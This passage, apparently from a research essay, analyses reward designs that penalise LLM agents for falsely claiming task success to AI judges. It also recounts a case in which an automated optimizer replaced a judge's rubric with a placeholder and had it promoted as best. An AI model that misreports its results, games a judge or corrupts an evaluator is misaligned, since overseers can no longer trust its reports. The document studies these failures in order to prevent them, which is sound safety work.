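where f is the chance that the judge accepts the false claim. The claim never earns less than the admission. Subtracting a penalty k for each rejected claim would make honesty the better choice when k is greater than 0.8f / (1 − f). At f = 0.05, a penalty of 0.05 is enough. At the 27.9% that Sun and colleagues measured for their desktop judge, it has to exceed 0.31.

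A programmatic checker could make the penalty more reliable. The checker would decide whether the task succeeded, and a language model would decide only whether the report claims success. The second question is easier than judging the work, and Advani's simple word patterns already answered it well. But if a pass earns 1 regardless of the report, and the only other term is a penalty for false claims, the agent does best by never claiming success. The reward also needs a bonus b for a true claim. An agent that expects to pass with probability p then gains from a claim when

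pb > (1 − p)k, or p > k / (b + k)

With b = 0.1 and k = 0.3, it should claim success only when it is more than 75% sure of passing.

This design could teach new habits of its own. An agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the outcome vague, unless silence about failure also counts as a claim of success. A checker that rejects valid solutions would penalize honest reports. If it accepts only 70% of correct results, even an agent that is certain it succeeded would have p = 0.7 and would learn not to claim success. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to give up early and admit it, since an admitted failure earns zero whether or not the agent keeps trying. If every attempt in a group fails and claims success, they all earn −0.3 and the policy learns nothing. If one of them admits failure instead, it gets the same advantage of 2.47 that a lone success would get, however small the penalty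 is.

Gaia2's verifier already divides the work in a similar way, and Hu and colleagues see a broader move toward composite rewards for GUI agents. When a mechanical check and a judge disagree, it matters which one takes precedence. In Wahi's prompt-optimization system, a failed check always overrides the judge's approval.

Wahi adopted such rules after an automated attempt to repair a judge went wrong. An optimizer was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its code-quality ratings closer to reference scores, and it replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained ratings, so the software defaulted to a score of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the empty rubric as the best version.

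Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. The same idea could be used to train agents to report honestly. If a task is impossible by design, every claim to have completed it is false, even if the checker would miss the failure. Such tasks would have to look like ordinary ones and make up a small share of training, or the agent might learn to report failure on tasks it could have finished.
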